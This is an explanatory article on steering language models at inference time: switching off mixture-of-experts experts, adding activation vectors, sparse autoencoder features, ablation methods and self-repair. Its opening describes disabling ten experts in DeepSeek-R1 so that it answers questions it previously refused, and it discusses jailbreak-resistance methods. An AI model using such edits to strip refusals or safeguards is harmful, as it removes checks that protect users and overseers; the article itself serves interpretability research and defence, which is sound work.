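# Steering language models at inference time: switching off experts, adding activation vectors and using sparse autoencoder features

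## What is inference-time steering, and which parts of a model can it reach?

Inference-time steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal computation while it runs, without retraining it. For example, in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) switched off ten small sub-networks (experts) in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model then answered many questions it had previously refused, including a harmless one about what had happened at the Berlin Wall the day before.

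Those ten experts are 0.07% of the experts of their type in the model. Other researchers leave the sub-networks unchanged and add a vector to the numbers that pass between them, or strengthen or weaken one vector from a learned dictionary. All of these edits rely on the parts of the model passing information to each other by addition.

### A forward pass

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. This calculation is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the model repeats the forward pass, each time with the newly chosen token added to the input.

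At the start of a pass, the model gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the open models that *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) examined. This vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream's values at a given layer and token position are an example of an activation.

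The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: a group of attention heads, then a feed-forward layer. (The name is unfortunate, since a "feed-forward layer" is only half a layer, but it is standard.) Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$u_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1}^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_{t}^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}\big(u_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

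The arguments of the two functions differ in an important way. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, attention heads read the residual streams of the current token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward layer works on the current position alone. An attention head computes a "query" vector $q_t$ for the current token and, for each position $t'$ it can read, a "key" $k_{t'}$ and a "value" $v_{t'}$. It weights the positions by

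$$a_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and adds the weighted mix of values, mapped back to full width, to the residual stream. (Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.) The feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

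Suppose the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". On the usual account, attention heads carry information about the tower to the final position, and feed-forward layers add the associated fact, Paris. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes these roles similarly, but only as tendencies: attention "primarily" routes information, and feed-forward layers "often" retrieve facts.

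After the final layer, the model uses only the last token's residual stream to predict the next token. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by a decoding matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities (*VISIT*, 2023).

If one unrolls the two equations above through all $L$ layers, the final residual stream turns out to be a plain sum:

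$$h_t^{(L)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

This is why a model can be steered without retraining. A researcher can remove one term from the sum, or add a term that no part of the model produced, and the rest of the calculation still runs. (The formula omits layer normalisation, which for a given input mostly amounts to a rescaling.) However, the later terms depend on the earlier ones. An edit at layer 10 changes what layers 11 and up receive, so their outputs change too, and the total effect can be much larger or smaller than the edit itself.

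### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all of every feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. This saves computation because the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

A small layer called the router makes the choice. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, the router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

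$$z_t = W h_t, \qquad p_t = \text{softmax}(z_t).$$

The router keeps the set $S_t$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and drops the others. It then rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one again, which gives the gate weights:

$$g_{t,e} = \frac{p_{t,e}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} p_{t,j}} \quad \text{for } e \in S_t.$$

The output of the layer is the weighted sum of what the selected experts $E_e$ compute, plus the output of any shared experts $E^{(s)}_j$, which skip the router and process every token:

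$$\text{MoE}(h_t) = \sum_{e \in S_t} g_{t,e}\, E_e(h_t) + \sum_{j} E^{(s)}_j(h_t).$$

This output goes into the residual stream, just as a dense feed-forward layer's output would. For example, suppose a layer has four routed experts with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k = 2$. The router selects the first two, and their gate weights are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The other two experts compute nothing for this token.

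A person could therefore change two separate quantities. The scores decide which experts run, and the gate weights decide how much each running expert counts. DeepSeek-R1 separates the two even in normal operation. It computes each expert's score independently with a sigmoid, instead of the softmax in the formulas above, and adds a small correction to each score so that no expert gets overloaded during training. The correction affects which experts are selected but isn't used to compute the gate weights.

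R1 inherits this design from its base model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 has 58 MoE layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router in each layer selects eight of the 256 for every token. That makes 14,848 routed experts, or 14,906 with the shared ones. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters in this family of models are active on any one token. The older Mixtral 8x22B has eight experts in each of 56 layers, or 448 altogether. Expert numbers don't correspond across layers or models, so expert 20 in one layer has nothing to do with expert 20 in the next.

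*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the design, argues that using only 8 or 16 experts per layer causes two problems: each expert has to handle unrelated material, and several experts store the same common knowledge. To address the first, the design splits the experts into smaller ones and selects more of them. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and selecting eight instead of two raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4,426,165,368. To address the second, the design includes a shared expert, which is meant to hold the knowledge every token needs so that the routed experts can specialise.

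If experts specialise, switching one off should remove something specific rather than make the model slightly worse at everything. The developers of Mixtral looked for experts that specialise in particular domains and found no evidence of any. Dahlke and colleagues suspect that Mixtral had too few experts per layer for specialisation to show, and this guess made R1 an attractive model to experiment on.

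### Directions in activation space

An activation with 2,048 entries is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Much of the work on steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. According to this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, there is for a concept such as "this text is in French" a direction $\phi$ with two properties. The projection $\phi^{\top} h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In its strong form the hypothesis holds that an activation is nothing but a weighted sum of such directions,

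$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

and in its weak form that this works for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak form, partly from the success of steering itself, and a growing pile of counterexamples to the strong one, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

A concept in the residual stream can correspond to any direction, not just to a single entry of the vector. This is because one could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the matrices to match, and the model would compute the same thing. There is some reason to look at individual entries in the middle of a feed-forward layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Since every component reads the same residual stream, a direction that a researcher finds at one layer may well mean something at others too.

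There is a further complication. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that models get round this by using directions that are only *nearly* at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space can hold vastly more. The price is interference. If the $\phi_i$ all have length one, the measured strength of concept $i$ is

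$$\phi_i^{\top} h \approx \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\, \phi_i^{\top}\phi_j,$$

so every other active concept leaks in a little. The same thing happens in reverse when somebody steers. Adding $c\,\phi_i$ to the activation shifts the reading of concept $j$ by $c\,\phi_j^{\top}\phi_i$. With an overlap of 0.05 and a push of $c = 20$, concept $j$ moves by 1, though nobody meant to touch it. If superposition is right, then some side effects are built into the geometry, and they grow with the strength of the push.

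It is still not known whether it is right. The main evidence is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as one would expect if many concepts have to share few dimensions. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues showing that neurons can come to behave this way even when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own.

### Three kinds of intervention

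The bluntest way to steer a model is to intervene on a component, which is any part of the network that can be accessed separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a feed-forward layer or an expert. Examples include switching off experts in DeepSeek-R1 and, conversely, making an expert contribute to tokens that the router would not have sent to it. This method can only be as precise as the model's own division into components.

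Intervening on a direction doesn't depend on the boundaries between components. The researcher obtains a steering vector, often by averaging the activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model runs. To suppress a behaviour, the researcher can instead remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The researcher has to know in advance which behaviour to look for, because the prompts define the vector.

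A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without that advance knowledge. It is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. One steers by raising or lowering a feature, or by fixing it at a set value. Somebody must first work out what each feature stands for, and training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute. Dahlke and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer experts, which are already part of the model.

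### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a model to behave differently write a better prompt, which is much simpler than steering. Those with more resources fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples of the behaviour they want.

| | Access needed | Cost | How to undo it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A chat window or API | Writing the text; extra tokens on every call | Delete the text | As long as the text stays in the model's context |
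| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | A curated dataset and a training run | Return to the old copy of the weights | Permanently, in the new version of the model |
| Inference-time steering | The weights, and control of the software that runs them | Finding the right experts, direction or features; little extra computation per token | Remove the edit | While the edit is in place; it can differ by request or even by token |

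Steering requires access to a model's internals. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a hosted model, in which the developer sees inputs, activations and weights, while a customer sends text through an API and gets text back. Such a customer can't steer the model in the sense meant here. Anyone with the right hardware can steer an open-weight model, but the hardware requirement is serious for a model the size of R1. Dahlke and colleagues used a cluster of eight H100 processors and had to modify the software that served the model.

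Preparation can take little compute. Te Lintelo and colleagues use a small auxiliary network to find the relevant experts, and training it takes under five minutes on a single H100. The edit is also cleaner to undo than a prompt or a training run, because the weights never changed. However, text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation, where the unsteered model will process it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether steering can achieve more than an instruction in the prompt, using the tendency of reasoning models to keep checking an answer they have already found. Across four MoE models and four benchmarks, editing the router scores of selected experts cut the number of generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. A system instruction to be concise and skip needless re-checks did less well. The comparison somewhat favours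 steering, because the team chose the experts for each benchmark on a separate development set but used a general instruction as the prompt. A prompt tuned with the same care might have closed part of the gap.

### Four questions about any intervention

The first question is whether the intervention changes the behaviour in the intended direction, and how often. This is the easiest question to answer, and most papers address it first.

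Disturbing any part of a network will change its output somehow, so an intervention's effect means little until one checks that it is specific to the chosen target. The standard check is a random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen experts or features, or to a random direction of equal length. When Wang and colleagues edited random experts, the models produced longer answers in 14 of 16 settings, which is good evidence that the shorter answers they had seen came from the experts they had picked.

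Steering can also change behavior it was not meant to change. For example, a model steered to stop re-checking its sums might also stop catching its mistakes, and a test that counts only tokens would not detect this. These off-target effects can occur in any ability, including ones that nobody thought to measure.

Barez and colleagues argue that successful steering gives evidence of causal influence but is not enough to explain the mechanism. An edit may affect several concepts at once, or produce the desired behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use, so its success does not show that the behaviour was stored in whatever the researcher edited. Even a direction that reliably increases or decreases refusal may not be the only way the model represents it.

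## What happens when a part of a model is switched off?

Researchers often study a part of a model by switching it off, which they call ablation. They overwrite one term of the sum that makes up the final residual stream and let the rest of the forward pass run. If the model then fails at something it could do before, the overwritten term was presumably involved. Researchers can ablate a single neuron, an expert, a whole layer, or only the part of an activation that lies along one direction.

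In early experiments, switching off part of a model had surprisingly little effect. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took an English-to-French translation model and set the output of each of the 96 attention heads in its encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) to zero, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. In most layers, the model did about as well with one head as with sixteen. But in the last layer that connects the encoder to the decoder, keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from about 36.

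The team then removed heads from throughout each model, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, an older language model, could lose 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply, even though a model can do without almost any single head.

Most heads may do very little, or they may do a lot while the rest of the model compensates when one is switched off. To tell which is true, we have to look at what the other components do during an ablation and at what "off" means.

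### Choosing a replacement value

A component can't simply be absent, because later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains, and zero is a value like any other. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements and propose a new one. Their proposal, optimal ablation, fixes the component at the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

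Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at the value $a$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the average runs over the prompts $\mathcal{D}$ of some task.

A toy example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a component produces a single number, which is also the model's output. On four equally common prompts, that number is 4, 5, 5 and 10. The error is the absolute difference between the model's normal output and its output with the component ablated.

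| Method | What replaces the component's output | Value in the example | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of prompts | 6 | 2 |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a prompt drawn at random from the set | 4, 5, 5 or 10 | 2.25 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | 5 | 1.5 |

The component looks four times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation, though it did exactly the same thing in both cases.

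If we add a later neuron that computes $\max(0, 3-a)$ from the component's output $a$ and subtracts twice the result from the model's output, the neuron outputs 0 on all four prompts, since $a$ never falls below 4. Zeroing the component gives the neuron an input it never normally gets, and it outputs 3. This lowers the model's output to −6 and doubles the average error to 12, while the other three methods give the same errors as before.

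Real models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because training only prepared the later layers to handle activations that actually occur. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" those layers by inserting false information, so that they process the prompt as if it were a different prompt or something unlike any training input.

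They measured both on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, using indirect object identification, a common task in experiments of this kind. The model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. They attribute the rest of the effect of those three methods to spoofing.

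Optimal ablation gives the smallest measured effect by construction, so a small effect alone doesn't show that it is the most accurate method. Its ranking of components is better evidence. A more careful procedure, which only works on tasks with a suitable structure, replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components much as this procedure did (a rank correlation of 0.907), and zeroing did noticeably worse (0.590). However, optimal ablation measures something slightly unusual, which is how well the model could perform without the component's information if given the best possible substitute.

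Even zero can be an active signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false version and placed every possible replacement value $v$ on one scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two versions and $\Delta$ is the other version's activation minus the current one's. A value of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal state, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the activation of the opposite version. Say a neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then $m = 4$, $\Delta = -4$, and zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives $\lambda = -2$. That isn't "off" at all: it is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. Mean ablation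 lands near neutral on average, but not for each pair.

The terminology can also be confusing. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean-ablating" a head means making it attend equally to every position it can read, so its output still depends on the prompt. The choice of method can also change which parts of a model appear necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a stripped-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their mean values.

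### Self-repair

Spoofing makes components look more important than they are, while self-repair makes them look less important because later components change their output and partly compensate for the component that was switched off.

Measuring it requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score (or logit) of the correct next token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much ablating it changes that score when later layers can respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

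In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on 15 other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output in this way, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the removed contribution to the later response explained 92% of the variance.

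Dropout can't be a necessary cause of this effect, because this model was trained without it. Some researchers had attributed the effect to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might lead it to develop backups.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models. For Pythia-1B, their main example, they used a million tokens of ordinary training text. To illustrate their measure, they explain that if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, and for some tokens the model did better without the head.

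Part of the explanation turned out to be almost embarrassingly simple. Before the model reads out its prediction, it divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it to respond, the change in the correct token's score is

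$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, and no component did anything.

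Rushing and Nanda estimate the share of this rescaling at roughly 30%, but treat that figure as a rough indication. Zeroing distorts the length most. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the factor shrank on 100% of tokens under zero ablation and on 90.66% under resampling. In another head, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even though the head had been pushing that score up, so zero ablation can hide a head's importance as well as exaggerate it.

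Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons that oppose what an earlier head writes. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the single most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

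### Does anything actually respond to the damage?

Work from 2026 mostly suggests that much of the compensation seen after ablation is ordinary activity that the ablation exposes, though the term "repair" implies a mechanism that lies idle until something breaks.

In five of seven families of open models, each layer partly undoes what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training, and the strength of the correction depended on how much the previous layer had contributed. Weakening a layer therefore leaves the next one with less to undo, which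 looks like repair. This can't explain every case, because the pattern was absent in GPT-2, and researchers first noticed backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small.

Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that self-repair does have a single explanation. In four models from different developers they found one or two "core" neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement. They weakened the core signal in steps and tracked how much each of 81 later units contributed. A backup that switched on after damage would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 followed a straight line,

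$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a slope $\gamma_r$ clearly different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, which makes them counterweights: they lean against the core signal in the intact model and lean less as it weakens. The lines also predicted intermediate steps that the team had left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

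This is good evidence against a dormant backup in that task, but weaker evidence for a universal law. The test covered only one kind of question and one answer token, and the team had picked units whose weights link them to words for truth and falsity. They extended the test to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results needn't conflict, because swapping a neuron's activation for its opposite may not shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

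How much the rest of a model compensates also depends on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models trained on the same data, and zeroed the heads that fetch the right name in the Mary-and-John task. They compared the models where the gap between the right and wrong names' scores shrank by 0.5 before compensation. The rest of the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, made up slightly more than the whole loss. In the largest, which has 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained.

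Some heads in the smaller model normally reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. These heads reduce it less once the signal they suppress is gone, so the smaller model can recover more this way. Other heads in the large model still compensate for the loss. When the team froze those heads at their normal output, the harm grew by about 0.30, even though the net response of the remaining heads had been only 0.07. Some heads may have been acting in the opposite direction, but the team didn't test this.

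The change with size looks abrupt rather than gradual. In a second comparison, with a loss of about 0.8, the three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters ended with no net harm, while more than half of the loss remained in the three with 2.8 billion or more. If this held for other tasks, ablation results would be less misleading in large models than the older studies suggest. Whether it does is not yet known, and even the largest model tested, at 12 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Training also matters. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning a model on the same task increased the self-repair of one of its heads.

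### Looking for a behaviour in one component

These results make it hard to locate a behaviour by removing components one at a time. Most single removals in Michel and colleagues' translation model had no measurable effect, and self-repair means that removing a head can have little effect even if the head normally contributes to the output.

Removing a group of components avoids some of that, but the damage may not be specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the heads and feed-forward layers behind six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models. For most tasks, zeroing the selected components hurt accuracy more than zeroing an equal number of random ones of the same types, which is the usual standard for success. But zeroing the components selected for other tasks did almost as much harm, with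 a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one selection method and 5.4 under another. The sets consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers, which are apparently necessary for nearly everything the models do. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

Heads and layers were too general to isolate a task, but individual neurons were more specific. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's. However, the neurons varied too much between examples to describe the task. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the set for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers.

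A random control therefore needs a companion test on unrelated tasks. Suppose removing a head takes away one ability and leaves others intact, while removing random heads has no such effect. This shows only that the head mattered on the prompts tested, compared with the particular value that replaced its output. When Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on text from different sources, the effects of removing each head correlated with the earlier ones, but far from perfectly. A different replacement value might have produced a ninth of the effect.

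## How are the experts tied to a behaviour found and overridden?

Anyone who runs an MoE model on their own hardware can record which experts the router selects for each token. Researchers can compare the selections on text that shows a behaviour with those on text that doesn't, then override the router for the experts whose use differs most. Switching off R1's 14,848 routed experts one at a time would take much longer, and self-repair might hide some of the important ones.

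### Counting the router's choices

Dahlke and colleagues applied this idea to the language in which R1 reasons. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese. The team asked it to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, putting the question in either language and sometimes requesting an answer in English or Chinese. R1 reasoned in English on 400 of the 600 prompts and in Chinese on the other 200. The team then looked for the experts that go with English reasoning, in four steps:

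1. For each prompt, count how many of its tokens the router sends to each expert.
2. Sort the prompts into classes by how R1 responded, here English or Chinese reasoning.
3. Average the counts within each class.
4. For each expert, subtract the average of the other class (or classes) from the average of the class of interest.

If $\bar n_c(e)$ is the average count for expert $e$ in class $c$, the score is

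$$R_{\text{English}}(e) = \bar n_{\text{English}}(e) - \bar n_{\text{Chinese}}(e).$$

An expert that handles six tokens of a typical "English" prompt and two of a typical "Chinese" one scores 4. The count stops before R1 writes its first word, so the score depends only on how the model processes the prompt. The team chose ten experts, each in a different layer, from layer 4 to layer 43.

This score is simple and has two weaknesses. The counts are totals, so a class with longer prompts gets higher numbers for nearly every expert, although using short prompts built from a template limits the problem. An expert might also score highly because it handles English words, even if it plays no part in choosing the reasoning language. Some prompts asked in Chinese for an English answer, which weakens the link between handling English words and choosing the reasoning language but doesn't remove it.

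One way to find these experts is to compare inputs that differ in little except the behaviour. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerMoE, a method that compares how often the router selects each expert on paired inputs showing opposite behaviours. One behaviour it steers is faithfulness, which roughly means keeping to the information in a supplied text. If the router selects an expert for 30% of the tokens in the faithful inputs and 12% in the unfaithful ones, the difference is 0.18. Using rates instead of totals reduces the effect of input length.

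However, SteerMoE requires someone to supply both halves of each pair. When te Lintelo and colleagues compared it with their own method for resisting jailbreaks, they kept the model's unsafe responses and wrote direct refusals as the safe halves. SteerMoE counts how often the router selects each expert on the response tokens, so an expert could have scored well just because it processes the stock words of a refusal.

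A label for a whole prompt or response is also too coarse for some behaviours. A reasoning model may plan, calculate and check its work many times within one answer. Wang and colleagues therefore split the model's reasoning into sentences or clauses, and had GPT-5.5 label each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. Every token takes the label of its segment. An expert's score for behaviour $b$ is the rise in its selection probability during that behaviour:

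$$a_b(e) = p(e \text{ selected} \mid b) - p(e \text{ selected}).$$

The team computes both probabilities within one layer and one dataset. An expert that the router selects for 20% of planning tokens and 8% of all tokens scores 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 for planning.

It may look odd that the second probability includes the planning tokens themselves. This turns out not to matter. If planning makes up a share $q$ of the tokens, then $p(e) = q\,p(e \mid b) + (1-q)\,p(e \mid \text{not } b)$, and so

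$$a_b(e) = (1-q)\,\big[p(e \mid b) - p(e \mid \text{not } b)\big].$$

The factor $1-q$ is the same for every expert, so comparing planning with everything else would have given the same ranking. The labels are a bigger worry, because Wang and colleagues relied on a single model as judge and report no comparison with human labellers. They acknowledge that planning and reflection are hard to separate when a sentence contains both a doubt and a proposed check.

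All three scores are differences, so they favour experts that the router uses often. Suppose that during some behaviour the router's use of one expert rises from 20% of tokens to 32%, and its use of another rises from 1% to 4%. The first expert has the larger difference (12 points against 3), although use of the second has quadrupled. Wang and colleagues mention a method, RICE, that scores experts by their normalised pointwise mutual information with words that mark thinking. This measure depends on the ratio, so it would rank the second expert higher.

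Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, use both kinds of information. For each language and layer they first take the experts that the router selects most often. They then ask what share of an expert's use belongs to one language:

$$W^{(\text{lang})}(e) = \frac{p^{(\text{lang})}(e)}{\sum_{\text{lang}'} p^{(\text{lang}')}(e)}.$$

If the router selects an expert for 30% of Swahili tokens and for 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages, the share for Swahili is 0.30/0.48, or 0.625. Chen and colleagues call an expert exclusive to a language when this share exceeds a threshold, and shared when no language reaches it. ("Shared" here describes how the router uses a routed expert. It has nothing to do with the always-on shared experts in models like R1.)

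### Experts just below the cut-off

All these methods examine only the experts in the router's top $k$. Te Lintelo and colleagues object that this misses an expert that always ranks $k+1$.

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$. On text that shows a behaviour, the router gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.01. On other text, it gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25. The router selects the first two experts every time, so all four have a difference of zero, even though the third expert's probability is almost six times as high when the behaviour is present.

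Counting selections is a reasonable way to find out what the unmodified model did, because an expert that never runs can't have contributed to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues use the scores of all experts to detect which behaviour is under way, but deliberately pick experts only by actual selections, since those measure participation in the computation. To strengthen a behaviour, however, the third expert is an obvious candidate to bring in, and a count would never suggest it.

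Te Lintelo and colleagues' own method, MASCing, learns from all the router scores. One of their test behaviours is political neutrality, which means declining to give a personal opinion on a political question while still offering neutral information. They asked the model 1,500 survey questions, each phrased in five ways. Two language models judged whether each response took a position, and the team dropped cases where the judges disagreed.

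They recorded the router's scores for every expert, layer and prompt token, and trained a small surrogate network to predict from these scores whether the model would take a position. The surrogate is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Both classes include political questions, along with some unrelated prompts, to keep the surrogate from succeeding just by recognising the topic.

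The team then froze the surrogate and searched for a fixed shift to the scores that would make it predict neutrality. Let $G$ be the recorded scores for a prompt, $f$ the surrogate, $y^*$ the desired prediction and $S$ a table with one entry per expert. The search minimises

$$\text{average over prompts of } \; \text{error}\big(f(G + \sigma S),\, y^*\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e} |S_e|.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary scores in each layer, which puts layers with large and small scores on the same scale. A positive entry raises an expert's score and a negative one lowers it. The second term penalises every non-zero entry, so the search concentrates on a few experts. Finally, the team sets entries smaller than 0.1 in magnitude to zero.

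The penalty was essential for this behaviour. Without it, the table for one Qwen3 model kept 5,083 of its 6,144 entries, and the model took no position on 19.2% of political questions, slightly fewer than the 20.9% without steering. The surrogate's prediction had changed, but the model's behaviour did not change as predicted. Te Lintelo and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes to an image fool a classifier.

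The evidence for their objection to counting is indirect. They built a version that learned from selections instead of scores, and it did worse, but it also forced experts on instead of shifting their scores, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. When they varied only the surrogate, the biggest loss came from shuffling the token order, which a plain count also discards. The information below the cut-off may well help, but nobody has isolated how much.

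### Switching an expert off

Once a researcher has a list of experts, they can override the router by editing either its scores or the gate weights.

Dahlke and colleagues edit the gate weights after the router has selected its $k$ experts as usual. If a listed expert is selected, they set its weight to zero and rescale the other weights to sum to one. They don't replace it, so the layer runs on $k-1$ experts for that token.

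Wang and colleagues edit the scores, following SteerMoE. They convert the scores to log-probabilities $s_e$ and move each expert they want to switch off below the lowest score in the layer, by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde s_e = \min_j s_j - \epsilon.$$

The router then selects experts using the edited scores. The expert with the next-highest score replaces the listed one, as long as at least $k$ experts remain available. Chen and colleagues do much the same by replacing the score with −1,000,000,000.

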